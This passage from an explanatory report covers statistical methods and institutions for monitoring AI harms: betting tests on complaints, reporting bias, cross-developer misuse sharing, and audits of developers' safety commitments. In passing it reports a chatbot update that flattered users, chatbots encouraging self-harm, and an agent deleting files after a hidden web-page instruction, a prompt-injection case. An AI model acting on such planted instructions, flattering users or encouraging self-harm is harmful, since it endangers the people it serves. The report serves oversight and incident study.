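Suppose the group makes up 20% of the population and β is 2, so βμ₀ is 0.4. With λ at 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the fortune by 1.3, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends 40% of the reports, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8). If it sends 60%, the fortune grows by about 7% per report in the long run.

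A gambler who never gets better than fair odds has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever turning $1 into $10, however long the game lasts. The same limit applies to an analyst who places imaginary bets, starting with $1, that a group's reports show a pattern of harm, at odds that are no better than fair if there is no pattern. If the analyst flags the group when the total reaches $10, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how often they check.

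Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, so the analyst divides the permitted error by the number of groups. The target rises from $10 to $290 for 29 groups and to $1,150 for 115. Because the fortune compounds, the number of reports needed rises more slowly than the target. At 7% growth per report, the fortune reaches $10 after about 34 reports, $290 after 83 and $1,150 after 103.

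If two groups are over-represented in the reports by the same factor, the test will usually flag the larger one first, so it might take a long time to detect harm to people with a rare illness.

### From more reports to more harm

A group may send more than its share of reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. Dai and colleagues handle this with an assumption. For any group, divide the number of reports (including false ones) by the number of people harmed. The assumption is that this figure is at most *b* times the figure for the whole population. The rest follows in four steps:

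1. A group's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. A group that makes up 20% of the population and sends 40% of the reports is reporting at twice the average rate.
2. A reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per person harmed.
3. The ratio in step 1 is therefore the group's relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate) multiplied by its relative readiness to report.
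4. If that ratio is at least β, and the readiness to report is at most *b* times the average, the relative risk is at least β/*b*.

With β at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so the group suffers at least 40% more harm than average. But if *b* is 2, the bound falls to 0.875, and the group might suffer less harm than average. The reports alone don't reveal *b*, so the conclusion depends on the value assumed for it.

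### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Doctors now know that the vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis in young men. The researchers replayed the reports in order of arrival to see how soon the test would have detected the increased risk.

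They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm, and set β at 2. They chose 2 on the assumption that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average rate for reports of all kinds. If that is right, false reports alone can't push a group's ratio above 2.

The betting test flagged men aged 18–29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. It flagged boys aged 12–17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, although regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until that month. Even with β at 3, it flagged the older group after 80 reports. The order of the reports mattered somewhat. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

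The result is impressive for so few reports, but the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. They note that published case studies had raised concerns about myocarditis in early 2021, so an administrator at the time might have known too. Otherwise, the administrator would have had to test many side effects. Testing 1,000 of them in 29 groups would raise the target from $290 to $290,000. Reaching it would take roughly twice as many reports of myocarditis.

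The statistical difficulty of not knowing where to look is therefore manageable. Drawing up the list of things to test may be harder. Vaccine reports use standard medical terms, but there is no standard vocabulary for the harms a chatbot can cause, so somebody has to sort free-text complaints into types first.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second experiment is closer to the biased lending tool. In 2021 journalists at The Markup, a news site, found that American lenders were refusing mortgages to some racial groups more often than to white applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints could have revealed this. Using 2019 data, they divided about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning modest debts compared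 with income.

Nobody had sent any complaints, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the second, everyone complained. The third reversed the first, so most of the people with the best reason to complain did not.

The table shows the average number of complaints the betting test needed to flag a group. The figure in brackets is that group's true relative risk.

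| β | Wronged applicants complain most | All refused applicants complain | Wronged applicants complain least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Raising β even slightly makes the test far slower, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which is statistically valid. Misleading complaints made the test flag groups sooner, but those groups had suffered slightly less harm. Such complaints were a much bigger problem for a quicker test, which relies on an approximation that holds only for large samples. At a β of 1.6, the quicker test needed only 271 complaints on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

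The betting test did better here than the β/*b* bound guarantees. In the last version, one group sent 2.7 times the average number of complaints per person harmed, so a β of 1.8 guarantees a relative risk of only 0.67. The flagged groups had an average relative risk of 1.76. But these data contained large disparities, and the researchers did not simulate a lender that treated everyone alike. With such a lender, a group that complained 2.7 times as readily could have been flagged without suffering any extra harm.

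The measure of harm is also questionable. It is the share of all applicants in a group who were financially healthy but refused, so it depends partly on how many were financially healthy. Suppose a bank refuses 10% of financially healthy applicants in every group. If 80% of one group's applicants are financially healthy and 50% of another's are, the measure is 8% for the first group and 5% for the second. The first group therefore appears to suffer 60% more harm, even though the bank treats both groups alike.

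### Who reports and who doesn't

City governments have better data on unequal reporting than AI researchers do, because they can send inspectors to check for problems such as potholes. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) compared 9.6 million complaints from New York residents with about a million official inspections, excluding those prompted by a complaint. Where conditions were equally bad, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported more.

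Balachandar and colleagues then trained a model on both complaints and inspections. Its predictions of conditions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with the inspection results as those of a model trained on complaints alone. The city had inspection data for only five of the 139 types of complaint, so a small amount of reliable evidence can correct the bias in a much larger set of reports.

Another method needs no inspections and instead compares how long second reports take to arrive. Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, the city knows the tree is there. If the second report arrives within a day in one area and after a week in another, people in the first area are evidently quicker to report. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes how researchers applied this idea to more than 100,000 reports in New York and 900,000 in Chicago and found large differences in reporting speed between richer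 and poorer areas.

Duplicate reports are rarely available for chatbots, because nobody else sees a private conversation. An administrator could instead survey randomly chosen users, the equivalent of a scheduled inspection. A random sample would probably miss a rare harm, but the administrator could ask about a common, minor fault, such as a wrong refund date, and compare the answers with the reports to learn which groups under-report. The administrator would then have to assume that those groups under-report serious harm too.

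Some people, such as children, rarely report harm themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children in three public databases, and every account came from a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or another third party. The databases also over-represent sudden, shocking events. A child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never experience a single event that anyone would think to report.

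### News coverage and bursts of reports

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision to the state, so researchers can check how well news coverage tracks these events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the media. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, so one explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The paper also used each source to classify every month by how serious the problem was, and the two classifications agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

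Abraham and colleagues recommend correcting incident counts for reporting delays, amount of use and public attention, which they measure with Google searches. They also want experts to interpret the results, because these statistical methods could not recover the true pattern from media reports alone.

Comparing each group's share of reports gives some protection against the effects of publicity. If a news story makes everyone seven times as likely to report, the shares stay the same. But surges are seldom that even. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that users of the Reddit forum wrote about 700 posts a day in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with a three-year average of 125. At least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional support or attachment to the chatbot, although OpenAI research found that such conversations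 made up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. The people who felt most strongly about the change were evidently much more likely to post.

An administrator can ask when the harm happened as well as when the person reported it. If 500 reports arrive after a newspaper story, and most describe events spread over the previous year, the story probably made people more willing to report. If the events cluster in the week after a software update, the update is a more likely explanation.

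### Organised false reports

People could fake reports about AI, much as fraudsters faked streams. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users and sends 200 of 1,000 genuine reports, matching its share of users. With β at 1.5, the true ratio counts as worrying only if the group's share of reports exceeds 30%. Adding about 143 fake reports in the group's name would push its share above that threshold. Fake reports can also hide a real problem. If the group sends 400 of the 1,000 genuine reports, about 334 fake reports in other groups' names would bring its share below 30%.

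Statisticians have built tests that tolerate some of this. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) presents one that keeps its false alarm rate even if an adversary corrupts a limited fraction of the data and adapts to what has arrived so far. But this protection makes a test less sensitive. If up to 15% of reports might be fake, a group whose genuine share is 30% could appear to send 40.5% (0.85 × 30% + 15%), so the administrator can't safely flag any share below that and would miss a group that genuinely sends 35%.

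The administrator also has to set the limit in advance. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), a paper on rigged leaderboards, notes that this kind of continuous estimate can't be useful without a known limit. It adds that existing tests assume a limit on corruption at each step, so they can't describe a burst. If 500 fake reports arrive overnight, nearly every report that night may be false, even though fakes are a small part of the year's total.

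Checking a random sample of reports against developers' logs would help to set the limit as well as guard against invented reports. If 10 out of 200 sampled reports turn out to be fake, the true share of fakes is probably below 10%. The administrator would have to keep checking, since an attacker could wait until after the first sample to send fake reports.

### When nobody knows how many people use a system

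An outside administrator often doesn't know what share of a system's users each group makes up, and an error in that share changes the ratio. If a group sends 40% of the reports and the administrator thinks it makes up 20% of users, the ratio is 2. If the group really makes up 25%, the ratio is 1.6. The developer usually has better figures, so the administrator should ask for them before asking for anything more sensitive.

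Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show what outsiders can do without them. They wanted to know whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous for Americans who talk to them about suicide or self-harm. The number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, which looks alarming. The researchers then combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of web traffic and user numbers:

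| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share of conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these estimates, the risk per conversation fell while the total harm grew. Mengesha and colleagues gave this reading a weight of 59%, and gave 10% to the possibility that the risk per conversation had risen. The number of database entries does not show either change.

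The totals are probably too high because the researchers took results from OpenAI's models in conversations that OpenAI called challenging and applied them to all chatbots. The trend is more reliable, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. If a source records 1% of cases in both years, it still shows the right percentage change. News databases don't record a constant share of cases when a few lawsuits suddenly make a subject famous.

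Another solution is to compare how often a topic comes up now with how often it came up before. Dai and colleagues used software to sort three years of r/ChatGPT posts into topics, then applied tests like the betting test to see whether any topic's share had grown. Posts about therapy and emotional attachment began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The method could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the flattering update, without any data from OpenAI.

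The Reddit study can't establish that GPT-4o caused the rise, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users. A topic's share can also grow because others shrink. If a forum's monthly posts fall from 1,000 to 600 because fewer people ask how to log in, a steady 20 posts about therapy rise from 2% of the total to 3.3%. Posts about basic use did decline over those three years, so an administrator would want to check the number of posts as well as the share.

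### What a flag justifies

When the test flags a group, the administrator has good reason to investigate but has not yet established a cause. Dai and colleagues likewise describe a flag as something that might prompt further inquiry. The flag may also be a false alarm. A body that monitored 50 faultless systems, with a 10% error level for each, could expect up to five false alarms, and it would be unfair to accuse those developers in public.

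Investigators can often test the suspected cause directly. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) treats an incident report as a causal claim and tests it by running the AI system repeatedly with and without the suspected hazard. Suppose an agent deletes files in six of 20 runs when a web page contains a hidden instruction, and in none of 20 runs when it doesn't. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. For a lending tool, investigators could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity.

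Failing to reproduce a reported harm doesn't show that the harm is rare. If nothing goes wrong in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, which would hurt many people in a system that millions use.

Even a correct flag may not help an individual victim in court, because the victim would struggle to prove what caused their own case, as would a refused loan applicant who suspected bias. If a group's relative risk is 1.4, the extra risk accounts for only 40 of every 140 cases in the group. The relative risk would have to exceed 2 before the extra risk was the more likely cause of any one case. A developer would have good reason to look for the fault and correct it at a much lower relative risk.

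## Detecting misuse spread across several AI companies

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to harm others. Reports about one system can expose a fault in it, but they are a poor way to catch someone who misuses several. A romance scammer might use one developer's model to write dating profiles, another's to translate messages and a third's to make pictures. Many people ask for these things for honest reasons, so the scammer looks only slightly odd to each developer.

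OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that malicious operators may use different models at different stages of their work. One Russian group that OpenAI banned had also tried to make videos with other companies' tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes an influence campaign that continued with other tools after OpenAI's model refused some requests. When other developers don't learn of a refusal, it protects the public much less.

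### What three companies can learn together

Suppose a million people use the models of three developers, and 1,000 of them are scammers. Each developer looks for a warning sign that appears in half of scammers' accounts and a tenth of honest users' accounts. The sign multiplies the odds that a user is a scammer by 5 (50% ÷ 10%). If the sign appears at *n* companies, and their evidence is independent, then

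odds after pooling = odds before × 5^*n*.

The odds start at 1 to 999, which gives these results:

| Companies where the sign appears | Scammers | Honest users | Chance that the user is a scammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular company | 500 | 99,900 | 0.5% |
| Two particular companies | 250 | 9,990 | 2.4% |
| All three | 125 | 999 | 11% |

A single company would have 100,400 suspicious accounts to review, which would take about 50,000 hours at half an hour each. The three companies together could start with the 1,124 users who show the sign at all three, and reviewing them would take 562 hours. But eight out of nine of those users are honest, so the companies would still need people to review each case before banning anyone. They would also miss 875 of the scammers if they reviewed only this group.

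The result depends heavily on whether the signs at the three companies are independent. If the sign of misuse is sending thousands of similar messages, an honest marketing firm will probably show it at all three. If exactly the same users show the sign at every company, checking the second and third adds no information and the chance stays at 0.5%. The companies also have to know that three accounts belong to the same person, which is often hard to establish.

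### Three existing programmes

Companies sometimes pass on tips informally. OpenAI banned accounts behind a Chinese operation after a lead from Meta, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025). Three programmes do this more formally:

- The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation supported by large AI developers. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models.
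- Lantern helps companies find child sexual exploitation on their services. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, launched it in 2023.
- The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database of hashes of terrorist material. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a company recognise a copy of a file without receiving the file.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Lantern | GIFCT database |
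|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 28 technology companies and three financial institutions | Technology companies, mainly online platforms |
| What they share | Weaknesses in models, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Web addresses, hashes, account details, keywords and prompts | Hashes of images, videos and texts |
| Published volume | None in its two 2026 updates | 983,602 items in 2025 | 408,000 distinct items in 2024 |
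| Published results | General statements | Action against 31,504 accounts in 2025 | Counts of emergency responses |
| Who checks | No outside body named | The Tech Coalition, with human rights reviews by a consultancy | A board of member companies, with an outside advisory committee |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for nine safety purposes, such as testing models and improving safeguards, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The agreement's category of threats covers attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A scammer who asks a chatbot to write love letters does neither, so the agreement seems to leave out most fraud and influence campaigns. The forum argues that a narrow scope brings the right specialists together and keeps companies taking part. That is a good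 reason to begin with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the narrow scope leaves ordinary misuse to informal tips.

Outsiders can't tell how well the agreement works. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and used them to improve security, but it gives no example that a reader could check. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether or how the forum enforces it. The forum plans to try sharing with other developers. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not currently a member.

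Developers have more to gain from sharing evidence of misuse when they are the victims than when a scam takes a pensioner's savings. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models.

Lantern has published much better evidence. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which Meta investigated a man distributing abuse images and shared its findings. Block, a payments company, then identified 18 accounts on its Cash App service that appeared to be used to buy or sell such material. Without Meta's findings, Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as suspicious. Microsoft found several related Xbox accounts, and police made multiple arrests.

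Lantern's totals are harder to interpret. Its companies acted against 102,082 accounts in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The figure fell by 69% in 2025, even though the number of participants grew, possibly because companies shared fewer account details. These made up only 6,941 of the 983,602 items in 2025, and most of the rest were web addresses and hashes. But companies choose whether to report their results, and the Tech Coalition warns that changes from year to year partly reflect how they count them, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the programme became less effective.

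Companies have contributed little to Lantern in their role as AI developers. Lantern received 5,641 items about AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 327 the year before, but all of them came from social media companies. Most were links to services that create fake nude images. The coalition wants to recruit more companies that offer AI products.

GIFCT's published figures mostly measure activity. GIFCT (2025) reported the 408,000 items in its database and said it had activated its emergency procedure seven times in 2024, after attacks with a significant online element. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports 14 activations in 2025. None of these figures shows how many posts companies removed or how often they removed the wrong ones. In GIFCT's *2025* (2025), the operating board calls the database critical, but board members are not neutral judges. Like audio fingerprints, hashes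 find only copies of known material, so they would miss most of what a chatbot writes.

A company must confirm a violation by manual review before it shares anything through Lantern, so the other companies receive strong evidence. Lantern was not designed to combine three weak suspicions that no company could act on alone, as the calculation above does.

### What OpenAI published in October 2026

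On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports described a research centre in Latin America that the group secretly ran. OpenAI thinks the centre's local staff did not know whom they were working for.

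The Russians also boasted of successes, and OpenAI checked these claims against news stories, fact-checks and official denials. It concluded that they had taken credit for some events they had nothing to do with. Other claims were better supported. The group said it had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to the coverage.

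OpenAI rates the impact of these campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the articles that OpenAI found appeared over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026.

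OpenAI did not name the outlets, which makes its count hard to check, but reporters identified some of them. NPR cites an NBC News finding that one, the Middle East Monitor, had run at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. The Middle East Monitor has since removed their author pages.

The Russian case also shows what another company might have missed. The group used ChatGPT to write scripts for fake recordings. In one recording the group spread, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. If another company's software produced the voice, that company would have seen only a short speech about water. OpenAI could see the purpose because the group had described so much of its work to ChatGPT.

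OpenAI gave information on both cases to the authorities and has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Nobody knows how many it missed. A published account helps journalists and the public understand a campaign, but another developer needs details it can search for in its own records, such as web addresses or account names.

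### Antitrust risk when rivals share information

Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other, because sharing plans can let them keep prices high or hold back products without a formal agreement. A warning that a phone number belongs to a scammer reveals no such plans, but one about an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities is riskier because it may reveal what a company is about to launch. The Frontier Model Forum's restrictions on the use of shared information are partly a response to this problem.

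In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The same reasoning should apply to most information about AI misuse, because sharing it, unlike a music society's licensing, does not set prices.

Developers have made the subject more contentious by asking for something much broader, an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow down AI development. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (an attempt to keep rivals out), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

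In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Their complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026)), including one in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver. The case could make company lawyers nervous about any contact between rivals, even though it is not about sharing evidence of misuse.

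A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would exempt only the sharing of threat information from antitrust law (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The exemption may not be strictly necessary. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that the law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Still, a narrow exemption would reassure cautious companies without allowing them to coordinate their releases.

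### Wrongful bans that spread

Rivals can also break antitrust law by agreeing to refuse the same customer. Deciding separately is safer for the companies and also protects customers. The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern before its launch, warned that evidence loses context when it moves between companies, and that a mistake does more harm if several companies act on it.

Suppose reviewers wrongly ban 5% of the honest users they examine. If three companies review a case separately and their errors are unrelated, an honest user has a one in 8,000 chance of losing all three accounts. The chance rises to one in 20 if two of the companies copy the first company's decision. About 50 of the 999 honest users in the earlier example would then lose all three accounts.

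Copying another company's decision also makes the evidence against a user look stronger than it is. If a second company bans a user because the first one did, a third may count two independent judgments when there was only one. Shared records should therefore show which decisions each company based on its own evidence.

Lantern requires each company to investigate for itself and act only if the user has broken that company's rules. It is hard to hold companies to this when reviews are expensive, and BSR noted that legal pressure could push them to act on everything they receive. When a shared item is corrected, the other companies also need to know. Lantern's companies deleted 44,210 items in 2025, some perhaps because they were wrong and others because a time limit had expired. After a deletion, the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and the type of item. This protects privacy but makes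 it harder to find people whom other companies banned because of a mistake.

### Privacy

To combine weak evidence, companies would have to share it before anyone had confirmed that a user did something wrong. In the earlier example, each company would send the others a list of 100,400 people, of whom 99,900 were honest. Sharing conversations would be even worse, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts.

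The companies could reduce the intrusion by using cryptographic methods that compare their lists and reveal only the entries common to all of them. In the example, they would learn the identities of 1,124 people, and each company could then review its own records on them. Most of those people would still be honest. The method also works only if the companies hold matching details about each person.

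Governments may also want access to a pool of suspicious accounts. According to BSR, Lantern's members agree not to accept contributions from government officials, to challenge officials' attempts to gain access, and to disclose any such attempt within 14 days. A pool of evidence about political influence campaigns would need stronger protection, because a government could try to use it against critics.

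### Leaving out the victims

Companies run all three programmes, and Lantern stores its data on a system that Meta developed. Songwriters elect the boards of traditional music societies, but a person who lost money to a scam has no vote in any of these programmes and can't find out whether a developer ignored a warning.

Companies can reasonably keep the shared data confidential, since publishing it would expose innocent users and help offenders. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if doing so triggers a duty to report to regulators. Companies could address both concerns and still include victims in oversight. BSR recommended that Lantern set up an advisory board with expertise in several fields and look into outside audits and access for trusted researchers. Victims' representatives could sit on such a board and see error rates, response times and audit results without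 seeing anyone's account.

Victims can also supply evidence that developers lack. A developer may see a request for a friendly message, while the person who received the message knows that a demand for money followed. If a scheme that collects victims' reports passed on the web address or phone number involved, several developers could search for it at the same time. They would start from a confirmed fraud instead of a list of 100,400 people, most of whom were doing nothing wrong.

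## Checking whether AI developers keep their commitments

A developer that promises to test every model before release and then skips a test may not harm anyone for a while. Until it does, there is no victim to report the broken promise, so somebody has to compare what the developer promised with what it did. How hard this is depends on where the evidence is.

### Public promises and private evidence

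| Commitment | Evidence | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document itself | Anyone |
| Publish a safety report with each new model | The dates of the release and the report | Anyone |
| Announce changes to a policy | The old and new versions | Anyone who saved the old one |
| Apply the framework to each release | Partly the safety report, partly internal test results | Outsiders in part, staff and auditors more fully |
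| Test a model before staff use it | Internal records | Staff and auditors |
| Protect model weights from theft | Security systems and access logs | Staff and auditors |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Outsiders can check the first two rows by comparing dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise to be open about its testing, though Google said it was meeting its commitments. Outsiders could establish the dates without access to Google's offices, although the two sides disagreed about what Google had promised.

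Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, for about 11 months, Anthropic ran its models without bioweapon filters in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 risk report. Ordinary users could not have noticed it, because their own chats did not show how Anthropic handled contractors' chats.

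Three collective methods work for most of the commitments in the table. Trackers compare public documents, auditors examine internal ones, and whistleblowers disclose what they have seen at work. Tracking takes by far the least work, since one small group can read 20 companies' policies for everyone.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

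OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and companies that signed early tended to do better than those that signed late.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights. They averaged 17%, or about eight of the 48 points available across three questions and 16 companies, and eleven of them earned no points.

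The scores are better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how well they behave. The 11 companies may have protected their weights. They had promised to do that but not to publish how, and a company with excellent but secret security would score zero, as would a company with no security at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. They also note that some signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them.

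The scoring also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have tested its models for years before it promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that specify what evidence would show they had been kept. They suggest that companies could publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment. That would make it easier to distinguish a company that did nothing from one that acted but didn't disclose it.

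### Trackers and report cards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each framework was supposed to define what level of risk would be intolerable and what the company would do if it could not keep a model below that level. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, set up a tracker to check which signatories had published a framework and how well it matched the pledge. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks in 2025.

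One of the 12, Elon Musk's xAI, published only a draft framework in time for the summit and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline in May 2025, and xAI published its framework in August. The criticism may have sped up publication, although xAI had already promised the revision.

The Midas Project also records changes to developers' policies. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. This is a clearer case of a tracker getting a result, but the result was a change to a web page, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had changed anything else.

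The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, publishes an index of letter grades for AI companies. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five got D or D−. A year earlier, Anthropic got C, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got D+. The improvement is hard to interpret because the institute changed the indicators and some of the reviewers in between.

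The index assesses much more than whether companies keep their promises. For example, no company got above a D for its plans to control superhuman AI, but a company can have a poor plan without breaking any promise. That grade depends on the reviewers' opinions, and a reader who thinks the danger is remote might grade the same evidence quite differently. The institute's campaigning gives critics another reason to doubt the grades, though the institute publishes the evidence behind them.

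Developers can raise their scores by publishing more documents, which is useful if the documents are accurate. But a developer that cares about its score will put its effort into whatever the graders can see.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR had much more access to private evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

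The speed matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than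 "less than two".

The public wording was arithmetically defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it hid how close Anthropic was to the line, and only someone with both versions could have noticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

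In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative.

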